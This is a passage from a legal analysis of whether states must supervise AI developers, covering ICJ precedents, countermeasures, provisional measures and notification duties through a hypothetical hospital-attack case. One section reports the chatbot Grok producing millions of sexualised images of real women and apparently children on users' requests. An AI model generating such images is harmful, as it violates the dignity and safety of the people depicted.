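A dispute between France and the United States in 1978 shows how this can work. France refused to let Pan Am passengers change to a smaller aircraft in London on their way to Paris. The United States thought this broke an aviation treaty and ordered Air France to stop its flights between Paris and Los Angeles. Before the order took effect, the two governments agreed to go to arbitration. The arbitrators upheld Pan Am's right and held that the American response was not clearly disproportionate. The threat led to a tribunal for a dispute that no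 court had been available to hear, which is what State B would need.

State B would find it harder to choose a proportionate response. France's breach was a refusal of landing rights, so the United States could refuse them in return, but it is much less obvious what response would match a failure to supervise a company. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* questions whether breaking into the attackers' computers would be proportionate to a host state's lack of care, and warns that countermeasures could escalate a dispute in which the two sides don't agree that anyone has broken the law. If a tribunal later found that State A had taken reasonable care, State B's response would itself have been unlawful.

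Small states also have little to withhold. Antigua and Barbuda won a World Trade Organization case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year. It has threatened to suspend them but apparently never has. State B might consider suspending State A's software patents in a similar way, though it would first have to weigh what it might lose in return.

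Other countries could add to State B's pressure by taking countermeasures too, but the ILC left open whether a state that has not itself been injured may do so. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, argue that every state may take countermeasures to enforce an ICJ judgment, because refusing to comply weakens the peaceful alternative to war on which all states depend. Their proposal is not yet settled law, and it would help State B only after it had won its case at the ICJ.

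#### Acting before the harm

A state can take countermeasures only after another state has breached a duty. If State B learns that State A is about to let a company release a dangerous model, it can't take countermeasures because State A will probably prove to have been careless. On Coco and Dias's reading, State A breaches the two customary principles only once harm has occurred, so State B would have to wait until its hospitals lost power. A duty that State A could breach earlier, such as a duty to notify, would let State B respond sooner, which matters more than the size of the response when the harm can't be undone.

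Under the ILC Articles, a state can plead necessity to justify breaking an obligation, even if the other state has committed no earlier breach. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Hungary pleaded necessity after abandoning its share of a joint dam project on the Danube, arguing that the dams threatened its drinking water and wildlife. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that necessity exists in customary law but rejected Hungary's plea, because the dangers were too uncertain to count as imminent and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. A government that pleaded necessity over a future AI model would probably fail for the same reasons, since experts disagree about the danger and the model may not exist yet.

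### Whether states obey the International Court of Justice

Most researchers who have examined the record think that states usually obey the ICJ, even though it has no enforcement powers. If they are right, this suggests that legal obligation has some force of its own.

Constanze Schulte examined the 27 cases in which, by the end of 2003, the Court had given a judgment on the merits that required some action, and found compliance generally satisfactory. In her view, states openly defied the Court only a few times, the last when the United States refused to accept the *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986. But Garay and colleagues report Colter Paulson's estimate that full compliance fell from 80 per cent of decisions between 1946 and 1987 to 60 per cent between 1987 and 2004.

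Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, tested a warning by Shigeru Oda, a former judge of the Court, that states would ignore judgments in cases they had not willingly joined. Llamzon looked at final judgments after *Nicaragua*, concentrating on five that had drawn complaints of non-compliance. He found that how a case came to court was a poor predictor of compliance, and that almost all of the decisions had achieved substantial, if imperfect, compliance. This is encouraging for a claimant like State B, which would have to sue an unwilling opponent.

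However, "substantial" is a broad term. One of the five judgments, issued in 1992, divided about 440 square kilometres of disputed land between El Salvador and Honduras. Both governments had agreed to the case and announced that they would accept the result. Ten years later they had marked only 120 miles of a 233-mile border, armed groups had clashed along it nearly every year, and Honduras had complained to the Security Council. Llamzon defines compliance as accepting a judgment as final and carrying it out reasonably in good faith, and acknowledges that this leaves researchers much discretion. A researcher with a stricter definition could count the same case as a failure.

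#### Why boundary cases flatter the record

The high figures come partly from the kind of dispute that reaches the Court. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers 29 decisions by the ICJ and its predecessor up to May 2007. Both sides carried out 25 of them, and another three after a further appeal to the Court. The only exception was the judgment on the Danube dams. All 16 decisions about territory ended in compliance.

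Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams argue in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (William & Mary Law Review, 2004) that a court can influence states without threatening them, because each side can predict from the ruling what the other will do. Suppose two countries claim the same island. If both send troops, each loses 10. If only one does, it gains 5 and the other loses 1. Once a court awards the island to one of them, the loser expects the winner to send troops, so it yields and loses 1 rather than fight and lose 10. The same reasoning applies without a court if the law is clear enough for both sides to see who is in the right.

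State B's claim is different. If a court ordered State A to pay $50 billion, State A would know exactly what State B expected but would still be $50 billion better off refusing, unless refusing led to other losses of that size. State A also saves money by supervising carelessly, whether or not State B knows what the law requires. A ruling could still help by settling what counts as adequate testing. Governments that already wanted to supervise developers could then adopt the same standard without fearing that others would undercut them.

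Governments comply much less often with orders to stop something they want to do. Compliance with provisional measures, the binding orders that the ICJ gives while a case is pending, has been around 50 per cent and falling, according to research that Garay and colleagues cite. But Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) points out that states have always complied when the Court ordered them to submit a report on what they had done. Governments apparently submit these reports even when they ignore the rest of an order. This may be useful in AI cases, since a report on how a state supervises its developers would give a claimant evidence that is otherwise hard to get.

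None of this research can show whether the duty to control private actors changes states' behaviour when nobody litigates it. Every case in these samples has a judgment, so there is no comparison group of states that owed the same duty and never went to court. The samples also include only states that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in some form. And a state can comply fully with a judgment about one factory while supervising its other factories as badly as before.

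### Whether a court's existence changes behaviour

Research on maritime disputes addresses this question more directly because it looks at disputes that never reached a judge. It covers 143 claims between pairs of states in Europe and the Americas from 1900 to 2001. States that had declared in advance which court should hear their disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had fewer maritime claims, negotiated more peacefully and needed judges less often. The proposed explanation is that states settle more easily when the threat of going to court is credible and they have a better idea of how the court would rule.

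*International Judicial Performance and the Law of the Sea*, a reply to that research, argues that the effect also depends on how well courts perform, including whether they clarify the law and whether states comply with them. Another difficulty is that a government may choose a court in advance because it already gets on with its neighbours. Even if the effect is real, it comes from a convention that usually lets one state take another to a tribunal. The prospect of a court case is unlikely to make State A negotiate if State B has no court in which to bring one.

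### European rulings and countries that were not parties

A judgment against one country might persuade others to change their conduct before anyone sues them. Helfer and Voeten (2014), in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change*, tested this with rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. They matched the rulings with the laws of every member of the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the court belongs. European attitudes were changing anyway, so they also tracked related policies on which the court had not ruled. If those policies had changed just as fast, the rulings would explain little of the change.

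The Monkey Cage's *The imperfect but real effects of international institutions on LGBT rights* (2013) summarizes research which found that an international court's ruling against one country substantially increased the chance that others would change their laws. Countries with high public acceptance and a secular, urban government changed without help from the court. Governments that relied on rural, religious or nationalist voters resisted regardless of its rulings. The rulings made a difference where the public was hostile but the government was not firmly opposed. In some countries, national judges could also use the rulings to strike down old laws.

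For AI, this suggests that a ruling would have the most effect in countries whose governments are undecided about regulating and face pressure not to. It might have very little effect where leaders regard AI companies as national champions.

But governments had good reason to pay attention to the European court, because their own citizens could take them there next. Some still changed their laws only after losing a case themselves. In 1981 the court ruled against Britain over a Northern Irish law that made sex between men a crime. The Republic of Ireland kept a similar law, lost its own case in 1988 and changed the law in 1993. Cyprus lost in 1993 and changed its law in 1998. A country that ignores a ruling about AI supervision does not face the same threat of claims from its citizens. It is also much easier to see whether a parliament has repealed a law than whether a regulator reads its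 test reports carefully, so even a researcher with plenty of AI rulings to examine would struggle to repeat the study.

### The response to Grok

Governments have already had to decide how to respond to harm from a foreign AI company. In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

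| Authority | Response in early 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| India | Gave X 72 hours to act and report back | Indian law on online platforms |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok for about three weeks | Indonesian rules on online content |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok for almost two weeks | Malaysian communications law |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok for several days | Philippine law |
| Britain | Its regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X | Online Safety Act |
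| European Union | The Commission opened formal proceedings against X | Digital Services Act |
| France | Prosecutors searched X's Paris offices | French criminal law |
| California | Its attorney general investigated xAI and ordered it to stop | California law |

All of these authorities acted against the company, and none appears to have accused the United States of breaching a duty to supervise it. In its main diplomatic intervention, the United States supported the company. Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, said that nothing was off the table if Britain banned X.

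The pressure worked quickly, at least in part. In the second week of January X restricted image generation to paying users, and a few days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. In early February Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced such images in some cases. Even so, the company changed its product within three weeks, whereas the Pulp Mills case took four years to reach a judgment.

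The governments had little need of the host state because they could put pressure on the company directly. X has users and advertisers in all of these countries, and offices in several. A claim against the United States would also have been fairly weak. The practice became public within days of spreading, California investigated almost at once, and Congress had already passed a law in 2025 requiring platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images. The United States could have cited all of this as evidence of reasonable care.

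State B could not protect its hospitals this way. Blocking a model in State B would not stop attackers elsewhere from using it, and a developer with no customers in State B would lose little from the block. Even Indonesia's block on Grok did not stop people abroad from making images of Indonesian women. Direct pressure on a company works best when the harm and the company's business are in the same place. When they aren't, the harmed state needs the host state's help, which is when the duty of care would matter.

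### Attacks carried out with American models

Attackers have already used AI models in ways that resemble State B's case, on a smaller scale. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations worldwide, including government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. China was blamed and rejected the accusation, but no government seems to have complained publicly that the United States had supervised Anthropic badly.

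In February 2026 the Israeli security company Gambit reported that an unidentified hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. Some of the agencies denied that their systems had been breached. Mexico would be a natural claimant, since its own institutions were the reported target and the developer is based in the neighbouring United States. But it does not appear to have raised the question of American legal responsibility with Washington. It would have had trouble showing that American officials knew of the danger beforehand, and these denials would have undermined any claim for compensation.

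### The cryptography findings

The most recent case concerns a danger that nobody is known to have exploited. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, named no algorithms in public and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

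The United States then briefed Britain. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency too saw no immediate threat. On 2 December, before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the newer standards.

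A careful host state would warn another country about a danger from its territory, and the *Corfu Channel* judgment held Albania responsible for failing to do so. But neither the two companies nor the two governments are known to have described the warnings as a legal duty. Britain and the United States routinely share intelligence, so the briefing would probably have happened anyway.

How other countries fared would be a better test. The number of governments the United States briefed isn't public. A government that wasn't briefed knows from the companies' statement that something is wrong, but not which of its systems are at risk. It might also worry that the governments with the details could use them for spying. It would have reason to argue that the United States owed it a proper warning, but it has barely had time to do so.

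### No formal accusation found

No state is known to have made a formal claim or protest accusing another of failing to control an AI developer. Some may have done so privately, since governments often keep diplomatic notes confidential. Ukraine's notes to Russia about terrorism financing became widely known because Ukraine relied on them in court.

The absence makes it harder for future claimants to rely on customary law. When Malaysia blocks Grok under its own communications law, it adds no evidence that the United States had a duty to act, though it doesn't count against such a duty either, since a state can act against the company without giving up its rights against the host state. But if governments deal with every AI incident this way for another ten years, a lawyer for State A will be able to argue, as Kenny does about cyber operations, that states never treated the duty as law. Harmed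 states could prevent this with little effort by mentioning the duty in their protests, even when they don't intend to make a claim, though others could later quote those protests back to them.

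## Duties a state can breach before any harm occurs

A state that wants to do more than protest must be able to identify a breach by the other state. If State A breaches its duty only when the hospitals lose power, the breach comes too late to help State B prevent an irreversible disaster.

Due diligence is usually considered an obligation of conduct, so State A can breach it in March if its officials fail to make the required effort, even if nobody attacks a hospital in June. On this view, State A is already in breach if it has let a dangerous model approach release without assessing it, regulating it or telling anyone about the risk.

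### Whether a failed effort is enough

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, even though the state must act as soon as it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. The Court relied on Article 14 of the ILC Articles, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. Coco and Dias take the same view of the no-harm principle.

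Suppose a hundred states supervise their developers as badly as State A does, and each runs a 2 per cent risk of an attack like the one on State B. Under the 2007 rule, only about two of them will break the law, although all hundred behave identically.

The rule has some merit. It gives a government until the last moment to correct itself, and judges don't have to estimate the danger of things that never happened. Longobardo questions it in *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result*, and it fits badly with the idea that the state owes only an effort. National laws often combine rules that are breached by conduct alone with rules that are breached only when harm occurs. A drunk driver commits an offence by driving, but owes compensation only after hitting someone. The dispute is over which kind of rule due diligence is, and the answer may differ from one duty to another.

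### Assessing, notifying and consulting

A state can breach some preventive duties before any harm occurs, even if the 2007 rule is right. In December 2010 Costa Rica began building a road, much of it beside the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. It did no environmental assessment first, citing an emergency over a border dispute. The ICJ held in 2015 that the project was risky enough to require an assessment in advance, and that later studies could not replace it. Costa Rica had therefore broken international law, even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had significantly harmed the river.

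The 2007 rule does not block a claim here because the state must finish an assessment before work starts. If work starts without one, the state has breached its duty, whether or not harm follows. However, Nicaragua got only a declaration of breach, as Argentina had in Pulp Mills. Costa Rica also built the road itself, so the court did not have to decide how closely it should have supervised a company.

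The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm describe the procedure in more detail. They cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people describe the risk from advanced AI. If they applied to State A, it would have to:

- assess the model before authorising its release;
- notify State B if the assessment showed a risk of significant harm there, and hand over the technical information;
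- wait up to six months for State B's reply before deciding;
- consult State B, if asked, about measures to reduce the risk.

If the talks failed, State A could go ahead without State B's consent, provided it took State B's interests into account. State A could also withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting its companies' trade secrets, though it would have to share as much as it could.

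The articles are not a treaty, and they cover only physical uses of territory, so it is doubtful that they apply to software. The six-month wait also fits AI development poorly, because a developer that issues a new version every three months would have two more ready by the end of it. Governments would probably agree to such a procedure only with a much shorter deadline, and only for a few models above some capability threshold.

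Assessment is the most important of these duties, because a government that never tests a model won't discover that it has anything to notify other states about. The law sets few requirements for what an assessment must contain. The ICJ said in Pulp Mills that each state decides this for itself, taking into account the size of the project and its likely effects. State A might therefore try to comply with a short memo that copied the developer's conclusions.

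Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, raises a similar problem. A backward-looking claim would depend on whether the spraying caused a particular drought and whether the host state had been careless. The cause may be impossible to establish, since droughts also happen without spraying. A forward-looking claim would depend on whether the state did what it was required to do before letting anyone spray, which a neighbour can find out.

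In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons in Mexico that carried a little sulphur dioxide. Nobody showed that the balloons did any damage. The Mexican government objected that it had received no notice and had not consented, and in January 2023 it announced a ban on such experiments. Like the governments that blocked Grok, Mexico dealt with the activity under its own law and does not appear to have accused the United States of anything.

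### The 2025 climate opinion

The ICJ's unanimous advisory opinion on climate change, issued in July 2025, supports the forward-looking approach. The Court held that the customary duty to prevent significant harm protects the climate, even though many states damage it at once, and that the standard of due diligence is "stringent". Due diligence requires states to make and enforce rules, keep up with the science, assess risks, and notify and consult other states. It also requires precaution, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay.

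The opinion would suit State B because, under it, a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction.

The Court also said that a state can be responsible whether or not its wrongful act caused harm, and that causation matters when a claimant asks for reparation. This view of responsibility is hard to reconcile with the 2007 ruling unless the duty to prevent genocide is a special case. The Court kept the test of a sufficiently direct and certain causal link for reparation. It accepted that the link between one state's emissions and particular damage is weaker than for local pollution, but said that proving it is not impossible.

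State B should be careful about relying on the word "stringent". The Court could treat the danger of climate change as established because governments had approved decades of scientific reports on it, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. State B has a better argument from the Court's view that risk depends on the severity of harm as well as its likelihood. The opinion also supports the argument by Druzin and his co-authors that precaution creates a duty to regulate AI, because the ICJ has now treated precaution as part of due diligence. But it did so for the environment, in an opinion that is not binding.

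### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ again addressed the duty to prevent genocide, in a case arising from military operations in 2017 against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority in Myanmar. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, reports that the Court found support for an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, and that more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

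The Gambia, a small West African country, filed the case in November 2019. It acted on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a summary by IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar.

#### A claimant that was not injured

In *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022), the ICJ held that any party to the convention may hold another responsible without showing a special interest, because all parties share an interest in preventing genocide. Myanmar's operations had not injured The Gambia, but the Court rejected Myanmar's argument that The Gambia therefore had no right to sue. Bangladesh, which received most of the refugees, had a reservation to the treaty's clause on the Court's jurisdiction, but this did not prevent The Gambia, which had no such reservation, from suing.

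The ILC Articles allow a state that is not itself injured to demand that a breach end and that the victims receive reparation. The Commission admitted that the reparation part went further than existing practice. Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig write in *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, that the Court has now ordered such reparation for the first time. Myanmar must allow displaced Rohingya to return and must restore their property, or pay compensation where that isn't possible. The Court will settle the amount in a later phase.

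This might help State B if it depended too heavily on State A to sue, because another country could sue instead. The climate opinion also helps because it described the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate as owed to all states. But neither ruling gives a court jurisdiction. The Gambia could sue only because it and Myanmar had both accepted the Genocide Convention's clause on jurisdiction, and no AI treaty has a similar clause.

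#### What the judges found

The Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first such finding it has made against a state. It also found, by the same margin, that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by people who acted alongside its forces. According to the unofficial guide, Myanmar did nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks. That finding brought the list of interstate rulings from ten to eleven.

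The judges found by 11 votes to 4 that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible, and by 14 to 1 that it had not passed the laws the convention requires. A court can establish that a law is missing without asking whether it would have saved anyone.

In *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, an article for Just Security, Pavlopoulos (2026) reads the judgment to mean that a state may breach the duty to prevent genocide once there is a serious risk of it. If that reading prevails, the Court has moved away from its 2007 rule, and a state could be in breach while there is still time to stop the killing. But the genocide in this case had already happened, so the outcome did not depend on the point, and judges in a later case could treat it as an aside.

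The judgment is also of limited use for AI because the Court was applying a treaty on genocide, mostly to the acts of an army. The civilians it blamed Myanmar for not restraining had joined soldiers in attacking villages. State A's developer would be running a lawful business, and State A has not agreed in any treaty to prevent misuse of AI models. State B could argue that a duty triggered by serious risk should work the same way for AI as for genocide, but the Court has not held that it does.

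#### Evidence from outside the country

Myanmar refused to let UN investigators in, so they worked mainly from interviews with refugees, satellite images and other material gathered from abroad. The table of contents of the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) lists Myanmar's non-cooperation under evidential weight, alongside the reports of two UN fact-finding bodies. The judges gave considerable weight to witness statements and six analytical reports from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), so a state can evidently lose a case even if it keeps investigators out.

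The judges disagreed most about the evidence. Marko Milanovic writes in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the dissenters accused the majority of taking a much more flexible approach to evidence than in earlier genocide cases. With six of fifteen judges dissenting, a slightly different bench might have rejected the same evidence.

No body like the IIMM investigates AI developers. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, reviews existing research and can't inspect laboratories. Its reports could help prove that a general danger was well known, but they would contain little about any particular unreleased model.

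#### What happened to the interim orders

The Court also considered whether Myanmar had obeyed the provisional measures it had ordered in January 2020. The judges had been unanimous in ordering them, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). Myanmar had to do everything in its power to prevent acts of genocide, keep its military and irregular units from committing them, preserve evidence, and report regularly. The 2026 judgment found that Myanmar had violated the order to preserve evidence. That finding came almost seven years after the order, too late to recover any evidence that had been lost.

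Myanmar has responded poorly to the final judgment so far. A week after the ruling, President Min Aung Hlaing said Myanmar would not comply with requirements it considered inappropriate, but did not say which ones (Reuters, *Myanmar says it will not fully comply with ICJ genocide orders*, 2026). Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done.

### Asking a court to stop a release

Preventing irreversible harm would require a court order before the release. A court can either order provisional measures soon after a case begins or, in its final judgment, order a state to stop a continuing breach.

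An order to cease can cover a government's decisions about other organisations. In 2014 the ICJ ordered Japan to revoke the whaling permits it had issued under a research programme and to issue no more under that programme. Australia had brought the case without claiming that the whaling had injured it. Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt, then resumed whaling there in late 2015 under a new programme. A court could similarly order State A to withdraw a developer's licence, but the whaling case took almost four years to decide, so provisional measures, ordered before judgment, are the only realistic way to stop a particular model.

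States have asked for such measures against several dangerous or irreversible acts:

| Request | What the claimant wanted to stop | Order | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia v. France, ICJ, 1973 | Nuclear tests in the Pacific | Avoid tests that drop fallout on Australia | France tested again that year and the next |
| Germany v. United States, ICJ, 1999 | The execution of a German citizen, Walter LaGrand | Take all available measures to delay it | Arizona executed him the same day |
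| Australia and New Zealand v. Japan, law of the sea tribunal, 1999 | Experimental tuna fishing | Stop it unless the others agree or the catch counts towards Japan's quota | An arbitral tribunal found in 2000 that it had no jurisdiction and revoked the order |
| Ireland v. Britain, law of the sea tribunal, 2001 | A nuclear fuel plant | No halt, but exchange information and consult | Britain started the plant within weeks |
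| Malaysia v. Singapore, law of the sea tribunal, 2003 | Land reclamation | Study the effects jointly and avoid irreparable harm | The two settled in 2005 |
| Argentina v. Uruguay, ICJ, 2006 | Construction of the pulp mills | None | One mill opened in 2007 |

The tuna order is the best example of precaution in litigation. The judges could not settle the scientific dispute about the fish stock, but they still issued an order, saying that the parties should proceed with "prudence and caution". The Malaysian case probably had the best result. Singapore was willing to cooperate, and both sides had experts look at the same facts. A state can accept that much more easily than an order to abandon a project.

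Suppose State B learns from a leaked test report that State A's developer will release the model in six weeks, and asks the ICJ to stop the release.

#### Jurisdiction and plausible rights

The Court would first ask whether it appears to have jurisdiction, a lighter test than the one it applies later. State B would still need State A's consent in some form. If State A's declaration required six months' notice, as Britain's does, the developer would have released the model long before State B could file.

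State B must then show that the rights it wants to protect are plausible. *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026) finds the content and scope of this test unclear. In 2020 the Court did not require The Gambia to prove genocidal intent before ordering measures against Myanmar, so State B should not have to prove its whole case either. It could claim a right not to suffer significant harm from activities under State A's control. State A would reply that no such right extends to published software. The Court might find the claim plausible without deciding whether State A is correct.

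#### Proof of risk

State B would have to show a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights. In the running example, a careless release carries a 2 per cent chance of an attack. State A could truthfully argue that there is a 98 per cent chance of no attack. State B would answer that a 2 per cent chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, and that patients who die in a blackout can't be compensated.

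State B should win that exchange under the reasoning of the Commission's prevention articles, because the articles cover disasters that are unlikely. The ICJ's test for provisional measures is less suited to unlikely disasters. It has worked best where the harm was already happening, as with continuing violence against the Rohingya, or was scheduled, as with an execution. Assuming a figure of 2 per cent is also generous to State B, since nobody can measure the chance of a new kind of attack so exactly. A demonstration that the model can break into a copy of a hospital's network would be more persuasive than any estimate.

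#### Urgency

State B could easily ask for an order too early or too late. In 2006 the ICJ refused to stop Uruguay from building two mills, partly because neither would start operating for at least a year, so building them posed no imminent threat to the river. A request made while a model was still in training might fail for the same reason. A request made after release may come too late, because a state can't recall a model that people have downloaded. If the developer runs the model only on its own servers, an order could still cut off access after release.

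The Court can order provisional measures quickly in urgent cases. It did so one day after Germany filed the LaGrand case, without a hearing, and about four weeks after South Africa filed its 2023 case against Israel. The Gambia waited ten weeks for its order. Six weeks might therefore be enough if State B learned the release date that far ahead, but developers often announce a model on the day they release it.

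#### Obedience

In 2001 the International Court of Justice ruled in the LaGrand case that its provisional measures are binding and that the United States had breached the one issued in that case. But states still disobey about half of the court's provisional measures.

A government willing to obey an ICJ order may also lack the legal power to do so. In 2004 the ICJ ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans. President Bush told state courts to comply, but the Supreme Court held in 2008 that neither the judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas, which executed one of the men that August. If no American statute let officials stop a model's release, an ICJ order would be unlikely to give them that power. The United States would still be responsible under international law, but the model would already be public.

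State B would probably do better to ask for less than a ban. It could ask the Court to order State A to test the model, share the results that concern hospitals, and delay the release by a few weeks while the hospitals fixed their systems. Judges have been more willing to order an exchange of information than to halt a project, and State A would lose less by obeying. State B should also ask for regular reports to the Court, since states tend to submit those.

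### What an early duty does without a court

In most cases State B would have no court to take its claim to, but a duty that applied before any harm would still let it question State A early. State B could ask whether State A had tested the model and when it planned to send the results, rather than waiting until after a blackout to argue about whether testing could have prevented the attack. Other governments could judge State A's answers without having to settle what caused any harm, which would make it easier for a bad reputation to fall on the right country.

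Any countermeasures State B took before an attack would have to be small, because its only injury would be that State A had failed to inform it. State B might suspend an agreement to share its own technical data, but it could hardly justify breaking a trade agreement over a missing test report.

The early duty may matter most inside State A's government, where a regulator can treat assessment and notification as steps to complete before approving a release. A vague duty to be careful gives officials much less guidance. However, officials may complete the steps without learning anything. If a developer writes the assessment and a ministry approves it without checking it, State A has formally complied without making State B's hospitals any safer.

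#### What State B would need to know

A duty to notify is hardest to use when a state breaks it completely, because if State A says nothing, State B may not know there is a model to ask about. The most dangerous models may also be ones with no release date, which a company uses internally or thieves could steal. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography with unreleased models, and no foreign government could have asked about these weaknesses until the companies disclosed them.

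To make a specific complaint, State B would need to know roughly what the model can do, whether State A had tested it or seen the developer's tests, and what safeguards would be in place at release. Safety reports cover some of this, but they are often published only on the day of release. A shared testing network would be better, because State B's own technical institute could test models before release and learn of the danger at the same time as State A. The institute would probably have to promise confidentiality in return, which might stop State B from using the results in a public dispute.

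Under the Commission's prevention articles, if State B has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk, it can send State A a documented request for an assessment and notification. If State A disagrees, it must give reasons and consult State B, and it may have to suspend the activity for a reasonable time. State B could make such a request about AI even if State A denied that the articles applied, which would at least put its warning on record.

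The 1991 Espoo Convention, an environmental treaty, goes further by letting a neighbour start an independent inquiry. It requires its members to assess certain projects that may cause significant harm across borders. Ukraine began digging a shipping canal through the Danube delta in 2004 without properly notifying or consulting Romania. Romania asked for an inquiry, and in 2006 a commission of experts unanimously found that the canal was likely to cause significant harm on the Romanian side. In 2008 the convention's members declared that Ukraine had broken its obligations. Romania didn't need a court or Ukraine's consent to start the inquiry, because Ukraine had accepted the procedure when it joined the convention.

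The procedure established the facts and the breach, but Ukraine kept the canal open. The experts' findings also took two years, which would be far too slow for AI. A similar treaty for AI would need inspectors who could examine a model within weeks, and the countries with the leading developers would have to join before anyone knew which model would cause the first dispute.
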